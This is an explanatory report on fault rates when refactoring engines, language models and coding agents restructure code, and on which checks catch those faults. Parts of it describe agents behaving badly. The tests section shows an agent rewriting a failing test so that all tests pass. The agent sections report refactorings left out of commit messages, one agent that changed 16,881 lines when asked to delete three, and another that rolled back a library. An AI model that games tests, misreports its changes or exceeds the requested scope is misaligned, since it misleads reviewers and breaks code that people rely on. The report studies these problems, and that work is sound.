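Python needs a different approach, because it has no compiler that rejects a call with the wrong arguments. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) uses static analysis to detect faulty refactorings by Rope, looking for type errors that appear only after the edit. This does part of the job that a compiler does in Java. Like a compiler, an analysis that looks only for type errors would miss faults that leave the types valid, such as the inlining of `extend` that Oliveira and colleagues found in Rope.

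### Refactoring by hand

An engine's failure rate is easier to interpret if we know how often programmers make mistakes when refactoring by hand. Evidence on those mistakes comes mainly from project histories. In *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues (2012) looked for refactorings in past versions of Java projects and checked whether the same changes had introduced bugs. They found that some kinds of refactoring were rarely harmful, while those that alter a class hierarchy, such as Pull Up Method, were often linked to bugs. Engines also have trouble with Pull Up refactorings. Wang and colleagues counted 31 bugs in them, more than in all kinds of renaming combined, excluding method and variable renaming.

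Researchers usually trace a bug to its origin with an algorithm called SZZ. It starts with the commit that fixed the bug, takes the lines that the fix changed, and searches the project's history for the commit that last touched them. If that earlier commit contains a refactoring, the refactoring is a possible cause of the bug.

SZZ can attribute a bug to the wrong change. Suppose one programmer writes a faulty discount formula in 2019, a second extracts it into its own method in 2021, and a third corrects it in 2022. The extraction was the last change to the line before the fix, so SZZ may attribute the bug to the refactoring, even though it didn't change the program's behavior.

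SZZ can also miss a refactoring that caused a bug. When a renamed field captures a reference in another file, the programmer may fix the bug by editing that reference. The refactoring never changed that line, so SZZ will trace the bug to the older commit that added it.

Tangled refactorings, which are mixed into a change made for another purpose, also make it harder to identify the cause of a bug. If one commit splits a method and adds a feature, a later bug may come from either part. Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti repeated the earlier study on a much larger set of projects in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) and confirmed the statistical link between refactoring and bugs. But when they read individual commits, they found less evidence that the refactorings themselves were the cause.

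Project histories also rarely record whether a programmer used an engine or edited the code by hand, so these studies mix the two. Their figures can't give a failure rate for manual refactoring or show whether an engine is safer. To find out, researchers would have to give programmers the same refactorings with and without an engine and run the same tests on both results.

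## How often do language models break programs when they refactor?

Because a language model has no transformation rules to search for bugs, researchers can only give it code to refactor and check the result. Reported failure rates range from under 2% of test results to more than half of all attempts. Much of that spread comes from differences in the task and in what counts as a failure.

In one of the earlier counts, *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected 180 refactorings that developers had made in Java projects, undid each one by hand, and asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Gemini 1.0 Pro to refactor the code again. The developers had made these changes after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Three experienced programmers graded the results. Thirteen of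 ChatGPT's 176 solutions (7.4%) and nine of Gemini's 137 (6.6%) changed the program's behavior or contained syntax errors. In response, the researchers designed RefactoringMirror, which repeats a model's edits with a refactoring engine.

The true rates were probably higher. The graders compared two versions of the code by eye, so they could easily have missed faults that appear only on unusual inputs. The task was also fairly easy, because the prompt named both the code to change and the refactoring to apply, and each refactoring centered on a single file.

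### Ten projects and four models

Cordeiro and colleagues relied on tests instead of graders and used far more code. They chose ten Java projects with at least 1,000 working tests each, and from each project they drew 1,000 pairs of a method and a test that exercises it. They asked four models to improve the code without changing its external behavior and let the models choose which refactorings to make.

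An attempt passed if the project compiled and every test linked to the code succeeded. The researchers left out any output in which a detection tool found no refactoring, so a model could not pass by returning the code unchanged.

| Model | Median pass rate across the ten projects |
|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% |

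Even GPT-4o failed about one time in five. Eclipse failed in only 1.4% of attempts when Gligoric and colleagues had it refactor Java projects, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they did not run the projects' tests, and because a refactoring engine like Eclipse's makes one well-defined edit at a time, whereas these models could rewrite a whole class.

The difference between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet could be due to chance, but both were significantly more reliable than StarCoder2. Some of their lead may exist because their training data included the projects. The researchers excluded every project in StarCoder2's published training data, but could not do the same for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, whose makers do not fully disclose their training data.

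Adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. The median pass rate was 75.3% without examples and between 73.3% and 73.6% with one, three or five. The researchers picked the examples at random from the same project. Such examples can show what a refactoring looks like, but they may contain no information about the code that depends on the method being refactored.

The scope of the edit made almost no difference either. Models passed 73.8% of the time when they refactored a method and 74.1% when they refactored a class. A class has more places to make a mistake, but it also gives the model more of the surrounding code, and the two effects may cancel out. The experiment did not cover refactorings that span several files.

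### Eight causes of failure

To find out why attempts failed, the researchers had GPT-4 summarize each error log in one sentence and grouped similar summaries by computer, which produced eight groups. The first author then labeled 300 failures by hand, up to 35 from each project. The manual labels agreed well with the automatic ones, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.78.

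The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood or invented context | 24.3% | The new code calls `order.isPaid()`, but no class has that method |
| Incorrect or inconsistent renaming | 15.3% | `cnt` becomes `count` in its declaration but not in a later loop |
| Added functionality or variables | 13.7% | The new code removes spaces from a password that the original left alone |
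| Incomplete code | 11.3% | A method ends without its `return` statement |
| Syntax and structural errors | 9.7% | A closing bracket is missing |
| Unhandled edge cases | 9.0% | The new code reads the first item of a list that may be empty |
| Wrong types | 8.7% | The new code stores text in a variable declared as an `int` |
| Variables out of scope or in conflict | 8.0% | A new helper method uses a variable that exists only in the old method |

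These causes overlap. For example, a new method that serves no purpose could count as invented context or as added functionality. The automatic grouping was also loose, with a silhouette score of 0.34, where 1 means clearly separate groups.

The sample probably reflects StarCoder2 more than the other models, because the main experiment used it to generate the refactorings. It was the weakest of the four, and stronger models are less likely to forget a bracket or stop in the middle of a method, so the mix of causes is probably different today.

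The compiler or a test caught all 300 failures, so they are a poor guide to silent faults. A missing bracket always stops compilation, but a test exposes a lost edge case only if it uses the right input. If the tests caught one in four lost edge cases and all other faults were caught, the 27 edge-case failures in the sample would represent 108. Edge cases would then make up 28% of all faults instead of 9%.

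The pass rates have the same weakness, because some attempts that passed must have contained faults that no test exposed. Differential fuzzing has found changed behavior in 19–35% of models' refactorings.

### Invented, added and omitted code

Because a language model writes the new version from scratch, it can make up something that does not exist, add something the original lacked, or leave something out.

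Invented code, such as a call to a nonexistent method, often fails visibly, but a false assumption about a real method is harder to notice. Suppose a method `find(id)` throws an unchecked exception for an unknown customer, and its caller catches the exception and creates a new customer record. A model that was not given the code of `find` may rewrite the caller as if `find` returned `null`, replacing the exception handler with a `null` check. The program still compiles and works for existing customers, but it fails for new ones.

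Added code can look like an improvement:

```python
def average(scores):                 # before
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)

def average(scores):                 # after
    if not scores:
        return 0
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

For an empty list, the original raises a `ZeroDivisionError` and the new version returns 0. A web page that used to catch the error and display "no ratings yet" now shows an average rating of 0. The extra check changes observable behavior, so it is not part of a refactoring, although a reviewer might welcome it as a bug fix and sometimes be right.

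Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026), in *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, give a real example of omitted code. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to refactor 100 Python classes. One class manages hotel bookings and has a method for checking in guests. In shortened form, with the model's new helper methods written out in place, the edit looks like this:

```python
def check_in(self, kind, rooms, name):       # before
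    booked = self.booked_rooms[kind]
    if name in booked:
        if rooms > booked[name]:
            return False
        elif rooms == booked[name]:
            booked.pop(name)
        else:
            booked[name] -= rooms

def check_in(self, kind, rooms, name):       # after
    booked = self.booked_rooms[kind]
    if name not in booked:
        return False
    if rooms == booked[name]:
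        booked.pop(name)
    else:
        booked[name] -= rooms
```

The original has separate cases for a guest who asks for more rooms than they booked, exactly as many, or fewer. The new version omits the first case. If a guest who booked two rooms tries to check in to three, the original returns `False` and leaves the booking unchanged, but the new version subtracts three from two and records a booking for −1 rooms. The new version also returns `False` for a guest without a booking, where the original returned `None`.

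The model had split the method into small helpers with descriptive names, so the new version looks tidy and the missing case is easy to overlook. The tests caught the fault because they include a case where a guest asks for too many rooms. Tests for this collection of classes cover 98.2% of the branches in the code, far more than in many real projects.

An edit can also pass the tests while leaving out most of what the programmer asked for. *SWE-Refactor*, the collection of real Java refactorings, reports an experiment in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini wrote the code and another reviewed it. Some of the remaining failures were empty methods that compiled and passed the tests. Only a separate tool, which checks the edited code for the requested refactoring, caught them.

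### Asking the same model again

The same request can produce different code each time, so Midolo and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. On average, 84.4% of the refactored classes passed all their tests, and this figure hardly varied between runs.

The model produced a correct version in all ten runs for 80% of the classes and in none of the runs for 11%. The remaining 9% or so passed in some runs and failed in others. Most failures therefore came from classes that the model got wrong every time, and generating more versions of those would not have helped.

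Programmers can also feed a model's output back to it and ask for further improvements. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 five times in a row to make Java code more readable. They began with 230 short pieces of code, along with versions that had meaningless names or no comments. Of the 230, 154 had usable tests, which the model did not receive.

Of 59,489 test results, 1,070 (1.8%) were failures. The model didn't cause all of them, since even the unedited code failed some tests because the researchers' setup differed from the original one, for example in how it marked the end of a line. Other failures came from superficial changes, such as rewording an error message that a test compared word for word, or changing a return type from `ArrayList`, a specific kind of list, to the more general `List`. Either change could still break a real caller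 that relied on the old form. The researchers reviewed the failures by hand and corrected a handful of tests.

The real faults typically affected an edge case, such as empty input, and left the rest of the code working. The share of tests that passed fell by less than one percentage point per round, and a later round occasionally repaired what an earlier one had broken. Most of the restructuring happened in the first round. The code changed less and less after that, so later rounds had fewer opportunities to introduce faults.

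The 1.8% is a share of individual test results, which makes it look much better than the rates from Cordeiro and colleagues. If a method has 20 tests and a refactoring breaks only the one for empty input, 5% of the test results are failures, but Cordeiro and colleagues would count the whole attempt as a failure.

The code was also easier to refactor than most, because the pieces were short and came from a public collection of common algorithms, much of which was probably in GPT-5.1's training data. The experiment is still useful because it tested a much newer model than the other studies of single methods and classes did.

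### Which refactorings go wrong

An average failure rate hides large differences between types of refactoring. In *Refactoring with LLMs*, Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on 53 refactorings from two Java projects, ANTLR4 and JUnit. They ran each of five kinds of prompt five times and counted how often the result compiled and how many additional tests failed. Results for eight of the 11 types appear below.

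| Refactoring | Compiled, GPT-4o-mini | Compiled, DeepSeek-V3 | New test failures per attempt, GPT-4o-mini | New test failures per attempt, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split Variable | 96.7% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Extract Variable | 91.0% | 94.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Extract Function | 61.1% | 67.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Replace Nested Conditional with Guard Clauses | 50.6% | 30.7% | 3.39 | 0.03 |
| Consolidate Conditional Expression | 41.6% | 40.0% | 0.01 | 0 |
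| Change Function Declaration | 35.2% | 22.4% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Slide Statements | 18.3% | 15.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Inline Variable | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both models did best with edits to a single variable, which depend on little outside the method. Changing a function's declaration was harder, probably because the prompt contained only the code to refactor, so the models could not update callers elsewhere.

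The figures for Inline Variable are odd, because replacing a variable with the expression it stores should be about as easy as the reverse, Extract Variable. Some refactorings had only a few examples, so the zeros may come from one or two awkward cases. They may also come from a problem in the program that inserted the models' code into the projects.

With GPT-4o-mini, Replace Nested Conditional with Guard Clauses caused an average of 3.39 new test failures, more than 100 times as many as any other refactoring. The results varied enormously between attempts, so a few edits that each broke many tests probably account for most of this figure. This refactoring turns nested conditions into a series of early returns. If the original code writes a log entry after all the conditions, a version that returns early skips that entry unless the model adds it before each `return`.

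For the other refactorings, code that compiled rarely caused new test failures, and with four of the five kinds of prompt, DeepSeek-V3 caused none. Most of the faults detected in this study were therefore compilation errors, which a Java programmer would notice immediately. Python would catch fewer of these errors before the program runs.

Success on textbook examples is a poor guide to success on real code. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues also gave the models short examples of 61 refactorings from Fowler's catalog. When the prompt included Fowler's steps, DeepSeek-V3 performed all 61 refactorings correctly, according to two researchers who checked the results by hand. With the same kind of prompt, only 41% of its refactorings in the real projects compiled.

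Results for GPT-3.5 differ even more. Midolo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model refactored 91% of a set of Python programs correctly on the first attempt. In *SWE-Refactor*, which uses code from 18 Java projects, 18% of GPT-3.5's edits compiled and passed the tests.

### What newer models have shown

In *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that erroneous code and missed or misunderstood requests were recurring problems. They also found that researchers define "accuracy" in many ways, and call for a standard measure. Research on this subject lags well behind the models. The review covers only peer-reviewed work published up to September 2025, so it has no results for models released since then.

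*SWE-Refactor* allows a rough comparison of older and newer models. An attempt succeeds if the code compiles, passes the tests and contains the requested refactoring. The best of nine older models, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded on 41.6% of 1,099 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex, a newer model working as a coding agent, succeeded on 75.5% of a sample of 200. Part of the improvement may come from the agent's access to the whole repository.

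The agent completed 82.6% of the tasks that involved a single refactoring but only 39.4% of those that combined two, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class. The second figure comes from just 33 tasks, so the agent's long-run rate on two-refactoring tasks could plausibly be between about 25% and 56%.

An edit can fail this benchmark without breaking the program. Most of the agent's failures were edits that carried out only part of the request or made a different change. DeepSeek-V3 produced 97 edits that compiled and passed the tests but did not count as successes, because the checking tool could not find the requested refactoring. GPT-5.1-Codex's 24.5% failure rate therefore does not measure how often it broke programs.

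The same caution applies to benchmarks with larger tasks. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 large refactorings from open-source projects. The score combines the projects' tests with rules that check whether new code patterns have replaced the old ones. The best agent scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, but no agent scored above 8% when told only which area of the code to improve. An agent that chose a different but safe refactoring would also have scored badly, so the low figure mainly measures disagreement with the original developers' choices.

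*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 170 refactorings in seven programming languages. The developers' own versions changed 11.5 files on average. GPT-5.2 completed 41.2% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 38.8%. These rates depend heavily on the agent program, the software that connects the model to the code. With a simpler agent program, GPT-5.2 completed 21.8%.

The agents' most common mistake was leaving calls, settings or test files unchanged, often after editing the central files correctly. Many such omissions cause visible errors because the unchanged code still relies on the old structure. The benchmark records only whether all tests passed, so it does not distinguish between compile errors, unfinished edits and changes in behavior.

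The REFINE experiment by Waseem and colleagues used even newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it measured how often the models changed an interface rather than how often they broke a program.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Those models probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, given the progress from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-5.1-Codex, but it is unknown how often they silently change a program's behavior. Even for GPT-5.1, the closest measurement is the 1.8% test failure rate on short pieces of well-known code.

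## What happens when coding agents refactor real repositories?

Refactoring benchmarks test models on explicit refactoring tasks. In everyday work, programmers more often ask a coding agent to fix a bug or add a feature, and the agent restructures some code along the way. The refactoring is then part of a larger change, where faults are harder to notice and count.

### How an agent's work differs from a single answer

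When a model gives a single answer, a person decides what to do with the code. An agent fixing a rounding error in invoices might edit two files, run the tests and follow an error message into a third file before submitting all the edits as one pull request.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists invented code as the main risk of single answers and unintended changes to the repository or its infrastructure as the main risk of agents. Agents repeatedly edit and test code, so they can use compile errors and failed tests to repair their mistakes before anyone else reads it. The faults that remain are therefore more likely to be ones that no test exposes. Each repair can also lead the agent to edit files that the programmer never mentioned.

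Agents also produce code much faster than people can read it. Li and colleagues found a developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after submitting 176 in the previous three years without one.

### Refactorings that the commit message leaves out

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied what agents refactor in open-source Java projects. Its data came from a collection described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents produced up to August 1, 2025. Removing tutorials, coursework and other toy projects left 14,998 commits from 1,613 projects. RefactoringMiner, a tool that compares two versions of Java code and recognizes 103 kinds of refactoring, found 51,412 refactorings in 5,789 of those commits.

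To see whether agents mentioned these refactorings, the researchers searched the commit messages for 87 words and phrases that programmers use when they refactor. In the latest version of the paper, 26.1% of all commits contained a refactoring and had a matching message. Commits without a matching message contained 36.6% of the refactorings. Ferdous and colleagues cite an earlier version, which put that share at over 53%.

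The true share of unannounced refactorings is probably higher than 36.6%, because the search terms include words beginning with "fix", "add" and "creat". A message such as "Add CSV export" would count as announcing a refactoring, even if the agent had also moved unrelated classes.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that unannounced refactoring tends to be sporadic, because commits that announce refactoring contain far more of it. The comparison is lopsided because every commit in the announced group contains at least one refactoring by definition, while about 9,200 of the 11,091 other commits contain none. Among commits that contain refactorings, unannounced ones average about ten refactorings and announced ones about eight.

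Refactoring that the message doesn't mention is easier to miss, because reviewers use the message to decide what to look for. Someone who reads "Fix invoice rounding" has little reason to check whether a renamed field has changed the program's JSON output.

### What agents refactor

For the commits that announced refactoring, the researchers sorted the edits into three levels and compared them with earlier figures for people.

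| What the refactoring changes | Example | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a signature or declaration | Rename Method | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| A signature or declaration and the code inside | Extract Method | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Only code inside a method | Rename Variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The two profiles are similar, but agents rename variables more than twice as often (7.6% of refactorings, compared with 3.3%). Nearly three quarters of the agents' refactorings change a signature or declaration, which other code may depend on. Some large counts are inflated by a few commits. For example, class moves make up 5.3% of the agents' refactorings, but about a third of these moves are in just five commits.

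Most of the commits aimed to make code easier to maintain (52.5%) or read (28.1%). They made classes slightly smaller and less complex but did not consistently reduce the number of code smells.

The projects merged 86.9% of the pull requests in the study, but a merged refactoring can still be faulty. RefactoringMiner recognizes the form of an edit, such as a renamed method, but does not check whether the program still behaves the same way. The study therefore shows what agents refactor but not how often they break something. Its results also mostly reflect OpenAI Codex, which produced 89.3% of the commits.

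### Tangled refactorings

People also mix refactoring into other work. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on the same 128 issues from Java projects, all bug reports or feature requests. None was mainly a request to refactor, so the researchers treated any refactoring in a solution as tangled, or mixed into other work. They used existing solutions from three agent programs, each paired with 12 language models. Of 4,608 attempts, 3,691 produced a usable patch, meaning a set of edits that can be applied to the project's code.

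| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3,691 | 128 |
| Patches with a tangled refactoring | 21.43% | 36.72% |
| Average number of refactorings per patch | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Different kinds of refactoring | 73 | 46 |

Agents therefore refactored less than people did. Part of the difference may be that the human patches were finished solutions, while many of the agents' patches did not solve the issue. The last row is not a fair comparison, because the agents had almost 29 times as many patches in total. Each model produced about 300 patches, and only two of the 12 models used more kinds of refactoring than the human developers.

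Of the 791 agent patches with a tangled refactoring, 398 were for issues where the human developer's solution also included refactoring. For the other 393, the human solution contained none, so the agent's refactoring was probably unnecessary.

The share of patches containing a tangled refactoring depended heavily on the agent program. It was 25.85% with SWE-agent, 22.04% with Agentless and 14.68% with OpenHands. Tian and colleagues suggest that agents refactor more when the program gives them more freedom. This fits SWE-agent but not OpenHands, which also lets the model choose its own steps and had the lowest rate.

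Averages also hide the occasional extreme case. In an open-source project outside the benchmark, somebody asked an agent to delete three lines of unused code, and it changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. The developers compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a serious memory error. In another project, an agent asked to increase a time limit in an unreliable test added so much extra code that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

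On the benchmark, OpenHands running Gemini 2.5 Pro produced two patches that rolled the Jackson library back to earlier versions, changing 476 files in one and 111 in the other. The researchers excluded both from their statistics because RefactoringMiner had wrongly counted the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings. These cases show how far an agent can stray from a request, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

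### Failed compilation

Tian and colleagues then tested whether patches with tangled refactorings were more likely to fail. They used logistic regression to adjust for the model, the agent program, the size of the patch and the difficulty of the issue. Patches with tangled refactorings had 58% lower odds of compiling. For example, if 80% of comparable patches without refactoring compiled, about 63% of those with refactoring would.

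One failed patch shows how this can happen. The issue asked for a Jackson class to support a new way of reading data, in which the caller supplies an existing object to update. A simplified version with shorter names is:

```java
abstract class Reader<T> {
    abstract T read(Input in);
}

class NodeReader<T> extends Reader<T> {
    T read(Input in) { ... }                // before
    T read(Input in, T target) { ... }      // after: replaces the line above
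}
```

The agent added a parameter to `NodeReader`'s existing `read` method, but `Reader` still requires a `read` method with one parameter, so the code does not compile. The human developer kept the old method and added a second one beside it, as did all 22 agent patches that solved the issue.

In other patches, the supposed refactoring was damage to the file. For an issue in Gson, another JSON library, an agent correctly added a parameter but also overwrote the top of the file with code from an unrelated test. RefactoringMiner recorded this as Move Class. Counting such accidents as refactoring makes the link between refactoring and failed compilation look stronger than it is.

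The regression found no significant overall link between tangled refactorings and functional correctness, which the researchers defined as passing all of the benchmark's tests. However, refactorings of methods were associated with 78% lower odds of passing, while removals, such as deleting a parameter, were associated with odds more than four times as high. These associations don't prove that the refactorings caused the outcomes.

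The overall result also does not show that tangled refactorings are harmless, since tests can miss silent behavior changes. Good solutions can fail these tests too, as 17 of the 128 human solutions did.

It is also hard to tell which refactorings were mistakes. As part of their repair method, RefUntangle, Tian and colleagues used two language models to review the patches that contained tangled refactorings. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 71% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. The researchers did not check these judgments against a large set of human ones. The patches came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents probably produce fewer that fail to compile.

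### Potential breaking changes

Ferdous and colleagues reported breaking-change rates for refactoring as part of a broader comparison of Python pull requests from the AIDev collection. They counted patches that contained at least one potential breaking change, where a patch is the changes to one file in one commit.

| Purpose of the pull request | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
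| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine maintenance) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better than people overall because they had lower rates for features and bug fixes, but their rate for refactoring was about one and a half times as high.

The detector behind these figures compares the syntax of each changed passage before and after the edit, looking for 17 patterns such as a deleted function or a changed parameter. Two researchers checked a sample of 94 detections and confirmed about 95% of them. But the detector does not look for callers or run any code, so it counts changes that could break a program, whether or not they did.

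Refactoring is especially likely to cause false alarms. Suppose an agent moves a function from `billing.py` to a new file called `rates.py`:

```python
# billing.py, before
def tax(price):
    return price * 0.2

# billing.py, after
from rates import tax
```

Files that contain `from billing import tax` still work, because the new line lets them import the function from `billing` as before. A detector that checks only syntax may still report the function as deleted, but it would miss a change from 0.2 to 0.02 that gives every caller the wrong tax.

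The gap for refactoring is also statistically uncertain. Ferdous and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance or report how many refactoring patches each group contained. Patches from the same pull request often resemble one another, so a few large pull requests can shift a rate considerably. This is a particular concern for the human rates, because human pull requests average about 36 patches each, compared with about five for agents.

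The categories are also imprecise. A language model gives each pull request in AIDev a single purpose label, so a refactoring mixed into a bug fix is counted as a bug fix.

### Confidence scores

An agent's high confidence in a pull request doesn't justify skipping the review. Ferdous and colleagues compared breaking changes with what they call the agents' confidence scores, and 99.9% of the pull requests scored 8, 9 or 10. The rate of potential breaking changes was 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10, so the rate at the highest score was only about a fifth lower than at the other two.

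However, these scores probably did not come from the coding agents. Ferdous and colleagues do not explain where they came from, and the published overview of AIDev's tables lists no confidence ratings by agents. The scores may instead come from the model that labeled each pull request's purpose. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used a similar method. GPT-4.1-mini labeled review comments and rated its confidence in each label from 1 to 10, and it rated 96.4% of the labels 8 or higher.

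If the scores in AIDev have the same origin, a 10 means only that the labeling model had high confidence in the category it gave a pull request, such as "bug fix". There would be little reason to expect such a score to predict breaking changes, and the result would not show how well agents judge their own edits.

### Company evidence

Company records can show what happens after a code change is deployed. Figures from two companies are public, but neither set separates refactoring from other work.

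*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company aimed to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The average per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of all pull requests. The study covers newer models than the studies of open-source projects do, up to Claude Opus 4.6.

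The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But if the share of faulty pull requests stays the same while the total grows, the number of faults grows too. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, AI multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4.

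Reverts are a weak measure of silent behavior changes because a team can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault and traces it to that change, and even then the team will often write a fix instead. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects and incidents, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

People also reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews grew from about 19% to 84%. With less human attention, an unannounced refactoring and any fault in it are more likely to go unnoticed.

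The figures from Meta look worse at first. They come from an investigation by Katie Paul for Reuters in August 2026, which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, lists the changes from the previous year:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
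| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | 36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | 40% |
| Time that employees spent fixing those incidents | 70% |

Incidents rose much less than code changes did. If both figures cover the same systems, major incidents per change fell by more than half. Incidents per improvement that reached users stayed about level. The average incident took roughly a fifth more working time to fix.

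These figures do not establish that AI-written code caused the additional incidents. Meta was reorganizing its teams around AI agents during the same period and laid off 10% of its workforce in May, as Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* notes. Losing people who knew the systems could have made incidents more common and slower to fix, even if code quality had stayed the same.

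## Which checks catch a broken refactoring, and what do they miss?

A check on a refactoring can fail by accepting a faulty edit or by rejecting a correct one. Recall is the share of faulty edits that the check catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct edits that it rejects. A check with high recall is of little use if it also rejects most correct edits.

### Compilers and type checkers

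A compiler examines every line of a program, whether or not any test runs it, and usually takes seconds or minutes. After a refactoring, it reports calls to methods that no longer exist, arguments of the wrong type and undeclared variables. For their study of language models as oracles, Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 faulty refactorings from bug reports about Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. The Java compiler rejects 185 of the resulting programs (82%) but accepts the other 41, all of which behave differently from the original.

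A compiler checks that the types fit together, but not that statements run in the right order. *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) describes refactorings that move individual statements from one method to another. The researchers applied them throughout commons-cli, a Java library for reading command-line options, and ran the library's tests after each edit. For one kind of move, only 26.8% of the edits passed. The failures came mainly from side effects happening in a different order, for example when two calls that add items to the same list swapped places. The researchers had chosen to let programmers judge the order of side effects, so the low pass rate reflects that choice and not a defect in the conditions their tool checks.

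For Python code with type annotations, a type checker gives part of the same protection.

### Existing tests

A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. It can catch a silent behavior change only if it runs the changed code on an input for which the old and new versions give different results, and checks the result that differs.

Many tests never reach the changed code. In *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing*, Rachatasumrit and Kim (2012) compared successive releases of three Java projects (JMeter, Ant and an XML security library). They used one tool to find refactorings and inspected the results by hand. They used another tool to trace which methods and fields each test used. The tests exercised only 160 of 738 refactored methods and fields (22%), compared with 20% of all changed code and 28% of the projects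 as a whole.

Test coverage of refactored code varied widely between releases. In one release of the XML library, tests exercised 24 of 34 refactored elements, but in one JMeter release they exercised one of 33. Coverage was below 10% for Inline Method and for replacing an unexplained number with a named constant. These releases are well over a decade old, and many projects now have better tests.

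However, tests can run the broken code without revealing the error. For example, two tests can run every line of the function that returns a saved setting or a default and still not show that a saved 0 is lost.

When a test fails, the refactoring didn't always cause the failure either. In the study by Rachatasumrit and Kim, 80 tests failed on a newer release, and 39 of them ran refactored code. In one of the 39, the fault occurred before the test reached the refactored method.

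The missing tests are often short. For each of the 41 behavior changes they report, Gheyi and colleagues provide a test that passes before the edit and fails after it. These tests average 15 lines, and the longest has 23. The hard part is thinking of the right input before anyone knows about the fault. In *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (2022), a study of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack, reviewers asked programmers to add unit tests before refactoring, because outdated tests do not guarantee a correct result.

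### Tests edited along with the code

A test offers less protection if the same edit changes both the test and the code. Some changes to tests are necessary. If a refactoring renames a method, the tests have to use the new name. But an edit can also change what a test expects. Suppose a coding agent refactors the function `average` and adds a check that returns 0 for an empty list, where the original raised an exception. A test fails, so the agent rewrites it:

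```python
def test_empty():                            # before
    with pytest.raises(ZeroDivisionError):
        average([])

def test_empty():                            # after
    assert average([]) == 0
```

All tests now pass, and the suite no longer protects the original behavior.

Running the old tests on the new code exposes the change, provided someone first updates the names and signatures that the refactoring was meant to alter. Running the new tests on the old code also exposes it, because the rewritten `test_empty` fails on the original `average`.

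An agent may also write new tests after an edit. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) had eight models write tests for 22,374 altered versions of Java and Python programs from a public collection. The models received only the altered code. When an alteration had changed the program's behavior, 23,977 of the 119,163 new tests failed, and over 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program.

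One of the programs reads several strings and counts the distinct ones. The researchers altered it to ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 then wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected count of 10, but the altered program printed 9. The researchers attribute such failures to models relying on programs memorized during training.

In a refactoring, a test like this would help because it would expose the lost string. But a model can't remember private code it has never seen. The other 95,186 tests passed on the altered programs, either because the change did not affect them or because the model had treated the new behavior as correct.

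New tests also fail when nothing is wrong. After harmless changes, such as adding an `else` branch that does nothing, only 79% of new tests passed, compared with 100% for the original programs. Some of that drop would probably have occurred without any change, because the researchers had kept only programs for which the model's first tests all passed. When each new test is run on both versions, one that passes on the old version and fails on the new one reveals a difference, while one that fails on both is probably wrong.

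### Review by people

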